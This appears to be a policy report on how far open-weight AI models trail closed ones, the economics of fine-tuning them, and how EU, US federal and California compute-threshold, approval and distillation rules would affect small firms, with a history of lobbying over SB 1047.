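How far open-weight models lag depends partly on the date of measurement. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. Averaging over several months avoids this problem. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, or eight points on its index, up from three months in a study covering 2023 to October 2025.

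Epoch's estimate also depends on the definition of catching up. Epoch treats an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model unless the closed model scores higher by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the average gap would be six months.

The choice of tests has an even larger effect. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and can tune their models to similar ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), this Chinese open-weight model scored 75% on a public software test, close to GPT-5.5's 81%. On a private test of translating programs into another language, it scored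 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also lost its lead within a few days. On 24 October, it was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index, with 60% of the weight on private questions or answers. Kimi scored 46 and Astra 57, and the gap between the best open-weight and closed models widened from 3 points to 12. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Even a gap this wide can mean that open-weight models are only three months behind, if the leading models are improving quickly.

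Open-weight models also lag further behind closed ones on longer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short cybersecurity tasks, but only one from November 2025 on long ones.

| Measurement | Period | Gap in time | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, progress index | December 2026 | 93 days | 337 against 368 |
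| Artificial Analysis, main index | October 2026 | Not measured | 46 against 58 |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test | 8 points |
| AISI, cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | Not given |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 overall | July 2026 | Level with a model from December 2025 | Not given |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | First half of 2026 | 8 to 10 months | Not given |

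Some testing errors make open models look worse than they are. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower the score. *How far behind are open models* also notes that some "private" tests may have given closed developers an advantage. But a company's own work is not in any public test, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model will perform on that work. They suggest that open models trail closed ones by closer to six months than three.

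It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. AISI measured a narrower gap in cybersecurity for recent models than for earlier ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculated that the length of task these models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware. But *How far behind are open models* found that the gap had grown since January 2025 on both public and private tests.

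### How much does the base model limit the result?

Fine-tuning would be a poor way to compete if it could only bring out abilities the base model already had, and there is some evidence that this is so. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given enough attempts. In those experiments, the training seemed to make good answers more reliable without teaching the models to solve new kinds of problem.

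Customers value reliability highly, however, and companies now use far more reinforcement learning. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro mainly by training its earlier K3 model with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, although it also changed part of the network's design. On a ranking based on more than 17,500 real working sessions, the model's margin over the average rose from 0.9% to 5.1%, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall.

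Moonshot's own test results show where the base model still matters. On a set of very hard academic questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 70% when it could use tools such as web search, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. Without tools, Kimi scored 51% and Opus scored 60%. Kimi's 65.7% on one command-line test was close to Opus's 66.4%, but on a similar test with scientific research tasks, Kimi scored 38% and Opus scored 63%. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to look things up and check its work, but it adds much less of the broad knowledge that comes from pretraining.

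Zvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was four to six months behind the leading closed models, with a smaller gap in later training than in pretraining. Cursor found that the better its model became at predicting code during continued pretraining, the better it performed after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning therefore can't fully make up for an outdated base model, so a small firm should expect to switch bases often.

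### The cost of running a large model

Anyone can download the best open-weight models, but few can run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. Mozilla's report lists at least 64 chips for running the model's predecessor. At an illustrative $4 per chip-hour, running 64 chips all year would cost about $2.2 million.

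Most firms avoid this by paying a host for each token. At $10 per million output tokens, ignoring the charge for input, a firm would have to produce about 600 million tokens a day before renting its own 64 chips became cheaper. A host can offer low prices because many customers share the same model, but a firm that has changed all the parameters needs its own copy, which may sit idle at night. LoRA partly solves this problem because a host can keep one copy of the base model and add each customer's small matrices as requests arrive.

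Training a model this large is also expensive. At 16 bytes per parameter, ordinary fine-tuning of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 45 terabytes of memory, more than 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips can hold. Many small firms will therefore choose a smaller base and accept the lower score. The difference may not matter for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports the group's 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from no more than a year earlier.

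Developers also struggle to turn open-weight models into finished products. In a survey for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put one into a live product, compared with 63% for closed models, according to Infobae's *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos de los cerrados* (2026). An analyst who worked on the survey attributed this more to a lack of mature tools and support than to the quality of the models.

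### Competing in applications and competing at the frontier

A law firm buying software to review leases needs a model that does that job reliably. Once a model can, price, privacy and convenience matter more to the firm than a few more points on a general benchmark. Fine-tuning makes markets like this much easier to enter, because a startup can spend thousands of dollars on computing instead of millions and put the rest of its money into data and customers.

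Open-weight models can do a growing number of jobs. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth, whereas hardly anyone used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 for valuable work. By August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models, had open weights.

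A fine-tuned model is at a disadvantage where customers will always pay for the most capable one. Its base is some months old, and the startup needs more time to adapt it. If the base is three months behind and the startup takes as long as Cursor did, the product will be nearly five months behind in general ability at launch. Incumbents also use reinforcement learning, with better bases and far more computing power. A startup can beat them on a task they have neglected, but it can't expect to beat them on every task at once.

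The companies that have come closest to the leaders have trained their own base models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 1% of the computation xAI had used for Grok 4 some six months earlier, and the two models' scores are almost the same. The figure for Grok is speculative, but the comparison suggests that an entrant can come within months of the frontier with far less computation than the leaders use. An entrant would probably still have to train a base model to overtake them, so fine-tuning does not answer the ladder argument in this part of the market.

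### Who keeps the profit?

An open-weight model can help a startup even if the startup never uses it, because it can limit what a closed provider charges. Suppose a startup's AI legal assistant earns $100 a month per customer with a closed model, or $90 with a fine-tuned open-weight model that costs $5 to run. The open-weight version leaves $85, so the startup would pay the closed provider at most $15 per customer, much less than the provider could otherwise charge.

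The startup may not keep the savings, because its competitors can download the same base model. If they also have similar data, the firms will undercut each other until most of the benefit goes to customers. A startup is likely to keep more of the profit if it has something competitors can't copy, such as confidential contracts to train on or a product that lawyers already use every day.

Cheaper computing can make this competition less profitable. In a theoretical model by Qian and colleagues, a provider rents two competing firms its AI model and the computing to fine-tune it. As computing gets cheaper, the provider and the firms' customers always gain, but the two firms' profits may fall. In an invented example of how this could happen, two firms each earn $20 million, and either can take $10 million of business from the other by fine-tuning when its rival does not. If fine-tuning costs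 $12 million, neither firm does it. If the cost falls to $5 million, both have to fine-tune to keep up, their market shares stay the same, and each ends up with $15 million.

That model has a single provider that keeps its weights private. If the weights were open, competition among hosts would make it harder for a provider to collect the gains. The two firms could still reduce each other's profits.

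Experience with one model can also tie a firm to it. Xu and colleagues assume that a firm gets better at adapting one family of models as it uses them, and that this experience helps less with a rival's models. In their model, the developer charges little at first if this effect is strong, so that the firm builds up experience and stays, but charges a high price while it can if the effect is weak. Open weights protect the firm from some of this, since nobody can take back a model it has downloaded. But the developer might keep the next version private, as Meta did in 2026 with Muse Spark after years of releasing its Llama models.

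Subsidies for firms that adapt models could also end up with the developers. In Xu and colleagues' model, the developer sometimes responds to a subsidy by raising its fee by more than the subsidy, so the firm ends up paying more than before.

Closed providers have earned most of the revenue so far, including 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That figure predates the strongest recent open-weight models and excludes what companies like Cursor earn from products built on open weights. Open-weight models also earn little partly because their prices are low, which benefits the firms that use them.

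Some open-weight developers want a share of that success. Moonshot's licence lets anyone modify Kimi K3.1 Pro and use it commercially, but a company that offers the model as a service and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must negotiate a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre. A startup offering the model as a service can therefore begin without paying Moonshot, but it may have to share its profits once its revenue passes that threshold.

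## Would restrictions on training cut off the supply of open-weight models?

Disclosure and audit rules like those already in force are unlikely to cut off the supply of open-weight models. A rule requiring approval could cut off the most capable ones, because regulators might refuse to approve models whose weights nobody can recall after release. But many of the best open-weight models come from China, where American officials can't easily stop companies from training them. American startups could lose access to these models through trade restrictions or a change of policy in Beijing, even if Congress never regulated training. By early December 2026, neither government had cut off private companies' access.

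### Who releases open-weight models?

A company that gives away a model usually hopes to sell something else.

| Supplier | Example | What the supplier gains |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Users of its own hosted service, and fees from large hosts |
| Tencent and Alibaba (China) | Hy4 preview, Qwen | Customers for their cloud services |
| Meta (US) | Llama | Outside improvements to its technology, and recruits |
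| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 3 | Businesses that pay for hosting and custom models |
| NVIDIA (US) | Nemotron 3 | Demand for its chips |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss | Developers who might otherwise choose Chinese models |
| Allen Institute for AI (US nonprofit) | OLMo 3 | Research that other scientists can reproduce |

Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). In two days in November, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Tencent promised those of Hy4, and Baidu released a base model with 280 billion parameters for other developers to fine-tune, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?*

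Chinese developers can earn money from hosting, fine-tuning services and platforms for AI agents, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). American critics also see a political motive. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". State funds and subsidised computing help the developers bear heavy losses.

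Several developers have become less willing to release the weights of their most capable models. OpenAI approved gpt-oss in August 2025 partly because it was less capable than the company's closed models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Meta delayed its largest Llama model that summer, citing safety concerns about future models, and kept its 2026 model Muse Spark closed. In August 2026 Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had done so for its top series. Three months later it offered a preview of Qwen4-Max by subscription only and announced no plan to release the weights, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*.

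Such decisions can affect whole countries. Singapore's SEA-LION V4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba stopped releasing good models, Singapore's developers would have to find another base or train their own.

### The "rogue" giant

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argued in *Old Moats for New Models* that small firms' best hope for a lively open-source ecosystem was a single "rogue" technology giant. They doubted that AI companies could keep their knowledge secret. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, and researchers produced several adapted versions within a month. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from startups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants.

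Secrecy was therefore a weak barrier to entry, but they expected incumbents to keep control of other things a competitor needs, such as computing power, private data, safety systems and the means to serve millions of users. One large developer might still give its models away, even if the others did not, to weaken its rivals, improve its own products or attract researchers.

They also saw two problems with relying on such a company. First, a free model could help startups that build applications but make it less profitable for anyone else to train a base model. Google's Android similarly gave phone makers a free alternative to Apple's system, but few companies then entered the market for operating systems. Second, the company could change its terms, and they doubted that Meta would keep releasing open-weight models.

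Meta has borne out that doubt, but one company's change of mind matters less than it would have in 2023, because several Chinese companies, including startups such as Moonshot, now release strong open-weight models. However, the Chinese government could restrict all of these companies at once. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

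In *Open (for Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) argue that even a reliable supply of open models would leave the industry concentrated. Open weights let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model, but they don't provide the resources to train one from scratch or run it for many customers. Large companies can also use openness to set the standards that others build on and to benefit from volunteers' work.

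Cheap training runs by newcomers such as Arcee have weakened the part of this argument about training, but the part about running models has held up better. In November, DeepSeek limited free users' conversations because it was short of chips and data centers, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. The company had raised about 150 billion yuan this year and reportedly planned to spend the largest share on its own data centers.

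Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Unbundling AI Openness* that a developer can separately open or close a model's weights, training data, code and documentation. Fine-tuners mainly need the weights and a licence to change them, so a law that restricted only the release of weights would seriously harm them, even if developers could still publish everything else.

### When does a firm that modifies a model become its developer?

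Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model without systemic risk, the company's duties cover only the modification, so it must document its changes and the new training data, for example. If the model poses systemic risk, the company also takes on the stricter duties for such models.

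Many developers don't publish how much computation they used. If a modifier can't find or estimate this figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. At the H100 prices used earlier, that much computation would cost about $4.6 million in the first case and $46,000 in the second. A small firm doing a lot of continued pretraining could pass the lower threshold, so it has a reason to choose a base model whose developer discloses how much computation it used.

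The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress, is less clear. The July House text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including "the original training run" and later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model using that much computation.

Suppose a startup uses 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. On one reading, a model's total includes all the computation used to train it, whoever did the work, so the startup has trained a frontier model. This reading also prevents two companies from staying under the threshold by splitting one large training run between them.

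On the other reading, only the startup's own computation counts. The definition of a frontier developer repeats the computation requirement already in the definition of a frontier model. Courts usually assume that every phrase in a law has a purpose, and the repetition would have one if it meant that the developer itself must have used 10^26 FLOP. The bill also directs officials to set thresholds that leave out developers whose activities present no catastrophic risk. This reading seems more likely, but a startup that could be fined up to $1 million a day might not want to rely on it.

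California's SB 53 counts a model's computation in almost the same words as the FRONTIER Act, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to reach the threshold. The startup has used only 10^23 FLOP, and the rest of the model's computation would not count toward its total. (SB 1047, an earlier California bill, set a separate threshold for fine-tuned models.) Copying SB 53's phrase into the FRONTIER Act would remove most of the doubt. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Representative Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November, so the sponsors could still make this change.

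The table applies these tests to the startup and to two companies from the previous section.

| Company | Original training (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | EU guideline | FRONTIER Act, if computation is inherited | FRONTIER Act, if not | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal software firm | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^22 | Not a provider | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cursor, with Composer 2 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | Provider, probably with systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
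| Startup | 2 × 10^26 | 10^23 | Not a provider | Frontier developer | Not covered | Not covered |

The EU test depends on how much computation the modifier used, so it covers Cursor, which used about three times as much as Moonshot had used to train the base model. An inheritance rule would instead depend on the size of the original model, so it would cover even a startup that had barely changed it.

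The original developer's spending would not count toward an inheriting startup's total, so the startup would have only the duties of the bill's lowest tier until it had spent $1 billion of its own. The question will matter more once open-weight models pass 10^26 FLOP. If Moonshot's training runs grow fivefold a year from Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, they will reach that level around October 2027. Kimi K3 has far more parameters than K2.5, so Moonshot could reach it sooner.

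The bill's emergency orders could also affect fine-tuners. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended a frontier model, the order would by default cover any version that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. The order would bind the original developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knew about the order and acted in concert with them. That last group might include a company with a commercial partnership like Cursor's, but might not include one that had only downloaded the weights.

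A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final order another 90, with renewals. A startup whose only product relied on the suspended model could lose four and a half months of sales because of a danger it had not created.

### Approval is harder to get for open weights

Supporters of approval rules have a serious reason to treat open weights differently, because a developer can switch off a closed model but not copies of an open one on other people's computers. People who have the weights can also fine-tune a model to stop it refusing harmful requests. The House Homeland Security Committee says the computing to do this to Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars.

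An American developer reported in September that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee also cites public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model in breaches of several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions.

An invented example shows how much the difference could matter to a regulator. A new model would bring $10 million a month in benefits for two years, but it has a 5% chance of having a hidden ability that would cause $300 million a month in damage.

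- If the weights are private, the developer discovers the problem after a month and switches the model off. The expected damage is $15 million and the expected benefit about $229 million.
- If the weights are public, the misuse continues for two years. The expected damage is $360 million and the benefit $240 million.

A regulator weighing risks against benefits would approve the closed release and refuse the open one. It could accept up to a 45% chance of hidden danger in the closed model, but only 3.3% in the open one. An approval rule could therefore stop most open releases near the frontier even if it had no provision on open weights.

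Advocates of open models accept part of the safety argument. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers concedes that open models are easier to misuse and perhaps impossible to withdraw, but argues that other people can also prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can fix software, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. In the example, if such defences ended the damage after three months, the regulator could accept a 27% chance that the open model is dangerous.

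The commentary also argues that approval and liability rules favour closed developers, who can more easily show that they control how people use their models. Keeping open models behind the frontier would leave customers dependent on a few companies whose systems they can't inspect or adapt. It recommends that governments allow open release by default and restrict it only on strong evidence. If necessary, governments could require developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release and explain their decision, which would be an audit rule in this report's terms.

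The commentary's claim that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages was still defensible when it was published in August 2025, but it is no longer a safe assumption about hacking. Its point about other defences is still good, but it depends on how quickly defenders can act. They can often fix vulnerable software within weeks, but they can't make people less vulnerable to a new disease that quickly.

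Staged release is a possible compromise. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service for 12 days before releasing the weights. A regulator could require a longer trial like this and approve the release of the weights only if nothing went wrong. But fine-tuners would get every new base model later, and a six-month trial would roughly triple the current three-month gap between the best open-weight and closed models.

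An American approval rule would be much easier to enforce against NVIDIA or Reflection AI than against Moonshot. If it stopped only American companies from releasing weights, American fine-tuners would depend even more on Chinese models.

### Will Washington restrict Chinese models?

The United States has no general ban on Chinese models. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*. In November the Trump administration was considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials hoped the publicity would discourage companies from using the models, but it was unclear whether the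 plan would go ahead.

The chairmen of the two House committees want stronger measures. On 20 November they recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The recommendations have no legal force. If the government adopted them, a startup could still use Kimi to build a shopping assistant, but it would need a different base model for software it sold to a federal agency.

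Officials have also considered adding more Chinese developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says that listing them would effectively block Americans from accessing their technology without a licence. But Zhipu is on the list, and anyone can still download its weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not listed any company over distillation by mid-October.

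A complete ban would set American fine-tuners back about three months on the index that Raschka used, which is the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The setback could grow, because American companies would have less reason to release good models if they no longer had to compete with free Chinese ones. Fine-tuners might also pay more, since the House committees found no American alternative that matched the Chinese models on both price and performance.

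Export controls could reduce the supply without restricting American users. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for some chip shipments to overseas data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu has delayed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The shortage and new defences against distillation might together put Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

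### The campaign against distillation

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, matters to fine-tuners because Chinese developers may use it to improve the base models that fine-tuners download, and because small firms can use it themselves. American companies want to stop competitors from distilling their models without permission. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that in July Anthropic called for tighter export controls and said that Chinese rivals were using distillation to catch up quickly.

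Anthropic has also made distillation technically harder. According to Zhou, users can extract a model's reasoning by altering earlier parts of a conversation, and in October Anthropic introduced a feature that stops them from doing so. DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with such defences. If the defences work, fine-tuners will receive weaker base models even without restrictions on open weights.

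Congress has not yet passed a law against distillation. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging it to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A milder bill introduced in late October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to work with companies on a definition of distillation attacks and voluntary standards for preventing them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). It went to the House science committee. Both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

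The definition could matter a great deal to small firms. A definition that covered only fraud, such as using thousands of fake accounts, would give an honest startup little to fear. But if it covered any training on another model's answers, closed developers could more easily treat ordinary customers as attackers. A startup could still distil from an open-weight model whose licence permitted it, as the legal firm did with Kimi in the earlier example.

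### Which routes would survive?

The table assumes that the rules apply above a compute threshold and that the government doesn't separately ban Chinese models.

| Rule | Fine-tuning models already released | Fine-tuning new models below the threshold | Fine-tuning new models above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Survives | Survives | Survives, though a modifier might have to report too |
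| Audit | Survives | Survives | Mostly survives; expensive audits could deter small suppliers |
| Approval | Survives unless officials restrict existing models | Survives | American supply could largely stop; Chinese releases might continue |
| Training cap | Survives unless the law requires withdrawal | Survives | No legal American supply, unless some companies may exceed the cap |

Only approval rules and caps seriously threaten the supply of new open-weight models above the threshold, and fine-tuners need those models to stay close to the leaders. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would leave suppliers plenty of room, since they could use 17 times as much computation as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would allow less than twice as much. Suppliers that reached the limit could keep improving their models with better methods, but leaders with permission to exceed it would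 have the same methods and growing amounts of computing power.

Models that are already public would remain useful for years in jobs such as reviewing leases, but they would soon fall behind in competitive markets. If nobody released another open-weight model after 3 December 2026, the best one would be about nine months behind the best closed models by June 2027 and 15 months behind by December 2027. On private tests, the gap was already eight to ten months earlier this year, so by that measure it would be 20 to 22 months after a year. A company selling a coding tool would probably notice the difference within months.

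## Do large AI companies support regulation in order to keep rivals out?

The lobbying record gives only limited support to the claim that large AI companies back regulation to keep rivals out. In 2024, Google, Meta and OpenAI all objected to California's SB 1047, which would have put heavy duties on anyone training a very large model. Anthropic has backed several AI laws and could gain from some of its own proposals, but it has also asked for exemptions for smaller companies. Outsiders can't be sure what its executives want, but a law's effect on newcomers depends on its text, whatever its supporters' motives.

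### Two theories about who wants regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Governments can tax, forbid and compel, so companies have good reason to seek the use of those powers. He predicted that any industry with enough political influence would try to control whether new competitors could enter.

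Stigler gave the example of American oil import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share the cash with every new company that entered the business. He also pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

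Stigler did not think that the largest companies always got their way, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US limited oil imports, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest. The exemptions for small developers in state AI laws could have a similar origin, since legislators hear from many startups and only a few frontier developers.

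A critic writing for ProMarket thinks Stigler overclaimed when he said that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but said that the same theory explained them. That makes the theory hard to refute, because any rule can be attributed to the industry or, if the industry opposes it, to some other group.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Bruce Yandle, 1983) described how sincere and self-interested people can support the same rule. Baptists want bars to close on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers want the same because they will sell more illegal alcohol. Yandle thought such alliances were most successful when the public was already worried about a real problem. In October 2026, *The American Conservative* applied the comparison to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and companies like Anthropic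 as the bootleggers.

### What should we expect to see?

If large AI companies mainly want to keep rivals out, they should favour rules that a newcomer must satisfy before it can sell anything, especially approval rules, and they should resist exemptions for small companies. They should also be unenthusiastic about laws like SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, whose heaviest duties fall on companies that already have substantial revenue. Newcomers and their investors should take the opposite positions.

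Under Yandle's theory, safety campaigners will also support many of the same laws. The campaigners' support is therefore weak evidence about what the companies want, and it doesn't show that the companies are insincere.

Altman's 2023 request for licensing and Amodei's 2026 proposal for a power to block models fit the first prediction. But both men also wanted lighter treatment for small developers, which contradicts the second. The fight over SB 1047 is a better test because companies had to respond to an actual bill.

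### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It had no revenue test, so a startup that spent $140 million on one training run would have had the same duties as Google.

Before training, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. It would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026 it would also have needed an annual outside audit. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10%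 of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a $140 million run, the maximum fines would have been $14 million and $42 million.

In this report's terms, SB 1047 was mainly an audit rule. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) supported the bill and stressed that it had no licensing regime. Developers would decide for themselves whether the risk was reasonable, and the attorney general could sue if they got it wrong.

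A company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer under the bill only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. That much computation costs about $42 million at the H100 prices used earlier, so almost no small firm would have reached the threshold. The original developer kept much of the responsibility for models fine-tuned below the threshold, and had to consider what others might do with modified versions. This protected fine-tuners but made it legally riskier to publish the weights of a covered model. The shutdown duty was less of a problem for open weights because it applied only to copies that the developer controlled.

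The $100 million test would also have limited the threshold drift described earlier. If the price of computing fell by 30%, a $139 million training run would cost about $97 million and fall outside the law. The bill also adjusted the $100 million figure for inflation.

### Who opposed it?

The table draws on the companies' letters, on reporting by The Markup (*Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024), Transformer (*Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*) and KQED, and on the explainer *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*.

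| Company or group | Place in the market in 2024 | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Incumbent | Opposed unless amended |
| OpenAI | Incumbent | Opposed; wanted federal rules |
| Meta | Large supplier of open-weight models | Objected that it would deter innovation |
| Microsoft | Major investor in OpenAI | No position; preferred a federal law |
| Anthropic | Challenger with a frontier model | Asked for changes, then gave qualified support |
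| xAI | One-year-old challenger | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported it |
| a16z and Y Combinator | Investors in startups, and in OpenAI | Opposed |
| More than 130 startup founders | Startups | Opposed |

If SB 1047 had been a good way to exclude rivals, Google and OpenAI should have welcomed it. They seem to have expected its duties to cost them more than they would gain from weaker competition. Among the heads of AI developers, the bill's strongest supporter was Musk, whose company was a newcomer.

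The startups' opposition fits the ladder argument better, although few of them were likely to spend $100 million on a training run. Startups that built on Meta's models had reason to worry about whether those models would remain available. Some objections were also inaccurate. Y Combinator organised a letter saying developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, a claim that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called "categorically false".

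a16z and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of small companies, but Transformer points out that both owned stakes in OpenAI. As shareholders, they would have gained from a law that protected OpenAI from competition. Their opposition suggests either that they didn't expect much protection or that they cared more about their other investments. a16z also says it has invested billions of dollars in companies that sell to the Pentagon, so its interests are broader than those of a typical startup.

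In a letter, OpenAI (2024) argued that national security was a federal matter and that differing state laws would slow innovation. It named three federal bills it supported, which would have backed the government's AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. As the letter describes them, none would have put new safety duties on developers. A company can sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state ones, but it risks little by saying so while Congress is unlikely to pass one. In September 2026 OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national rules.

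### What did Anthropic ask for?

A company's proposed amendments can be better evidence of its aims than its final position. Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee in July that it did not support SB 1047 as it stood. Most of the changes it wanted would have made the bill easier for both newcomers and Anthropic to comply with.

- The state would stop judging the content of safety plans in advance. It would mainly punish companies that had no plan or lied about it, and a poor plan would count against a developer in court after a catastrophe.
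- Legislators would drop a proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division, partly because it might end up harming startups and independent developers.
- Officials could raise the compute and cost thresholds to exempt more models.
- A fine-tuned model would count as new only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $500 million, that would be $50 million.

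One of Anthropic's requests might have hurt smaller companies. It wanted to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing and AI models, calling the section unrelated to safety. Uniform prices could have stopped suppliers from offering their biggest customers better terms. The later text of the bill does not include the section.

The legislature accepted many but not all of Anthropic's amendments. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh" its costs, though it was not certain of this. It said that companies like itself could feasibly meet the burden and that smaller ones would be largely exempt. Newsom vetoed the bill.

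None of this rules out self-interest. Anthropic already had a safety plan, so a duty to publish one would have burdened it less than it would have burdened a competitor without one. But a company trying to keep rivals out would have been unlikely to ask for fewer duties and higher thresholds.

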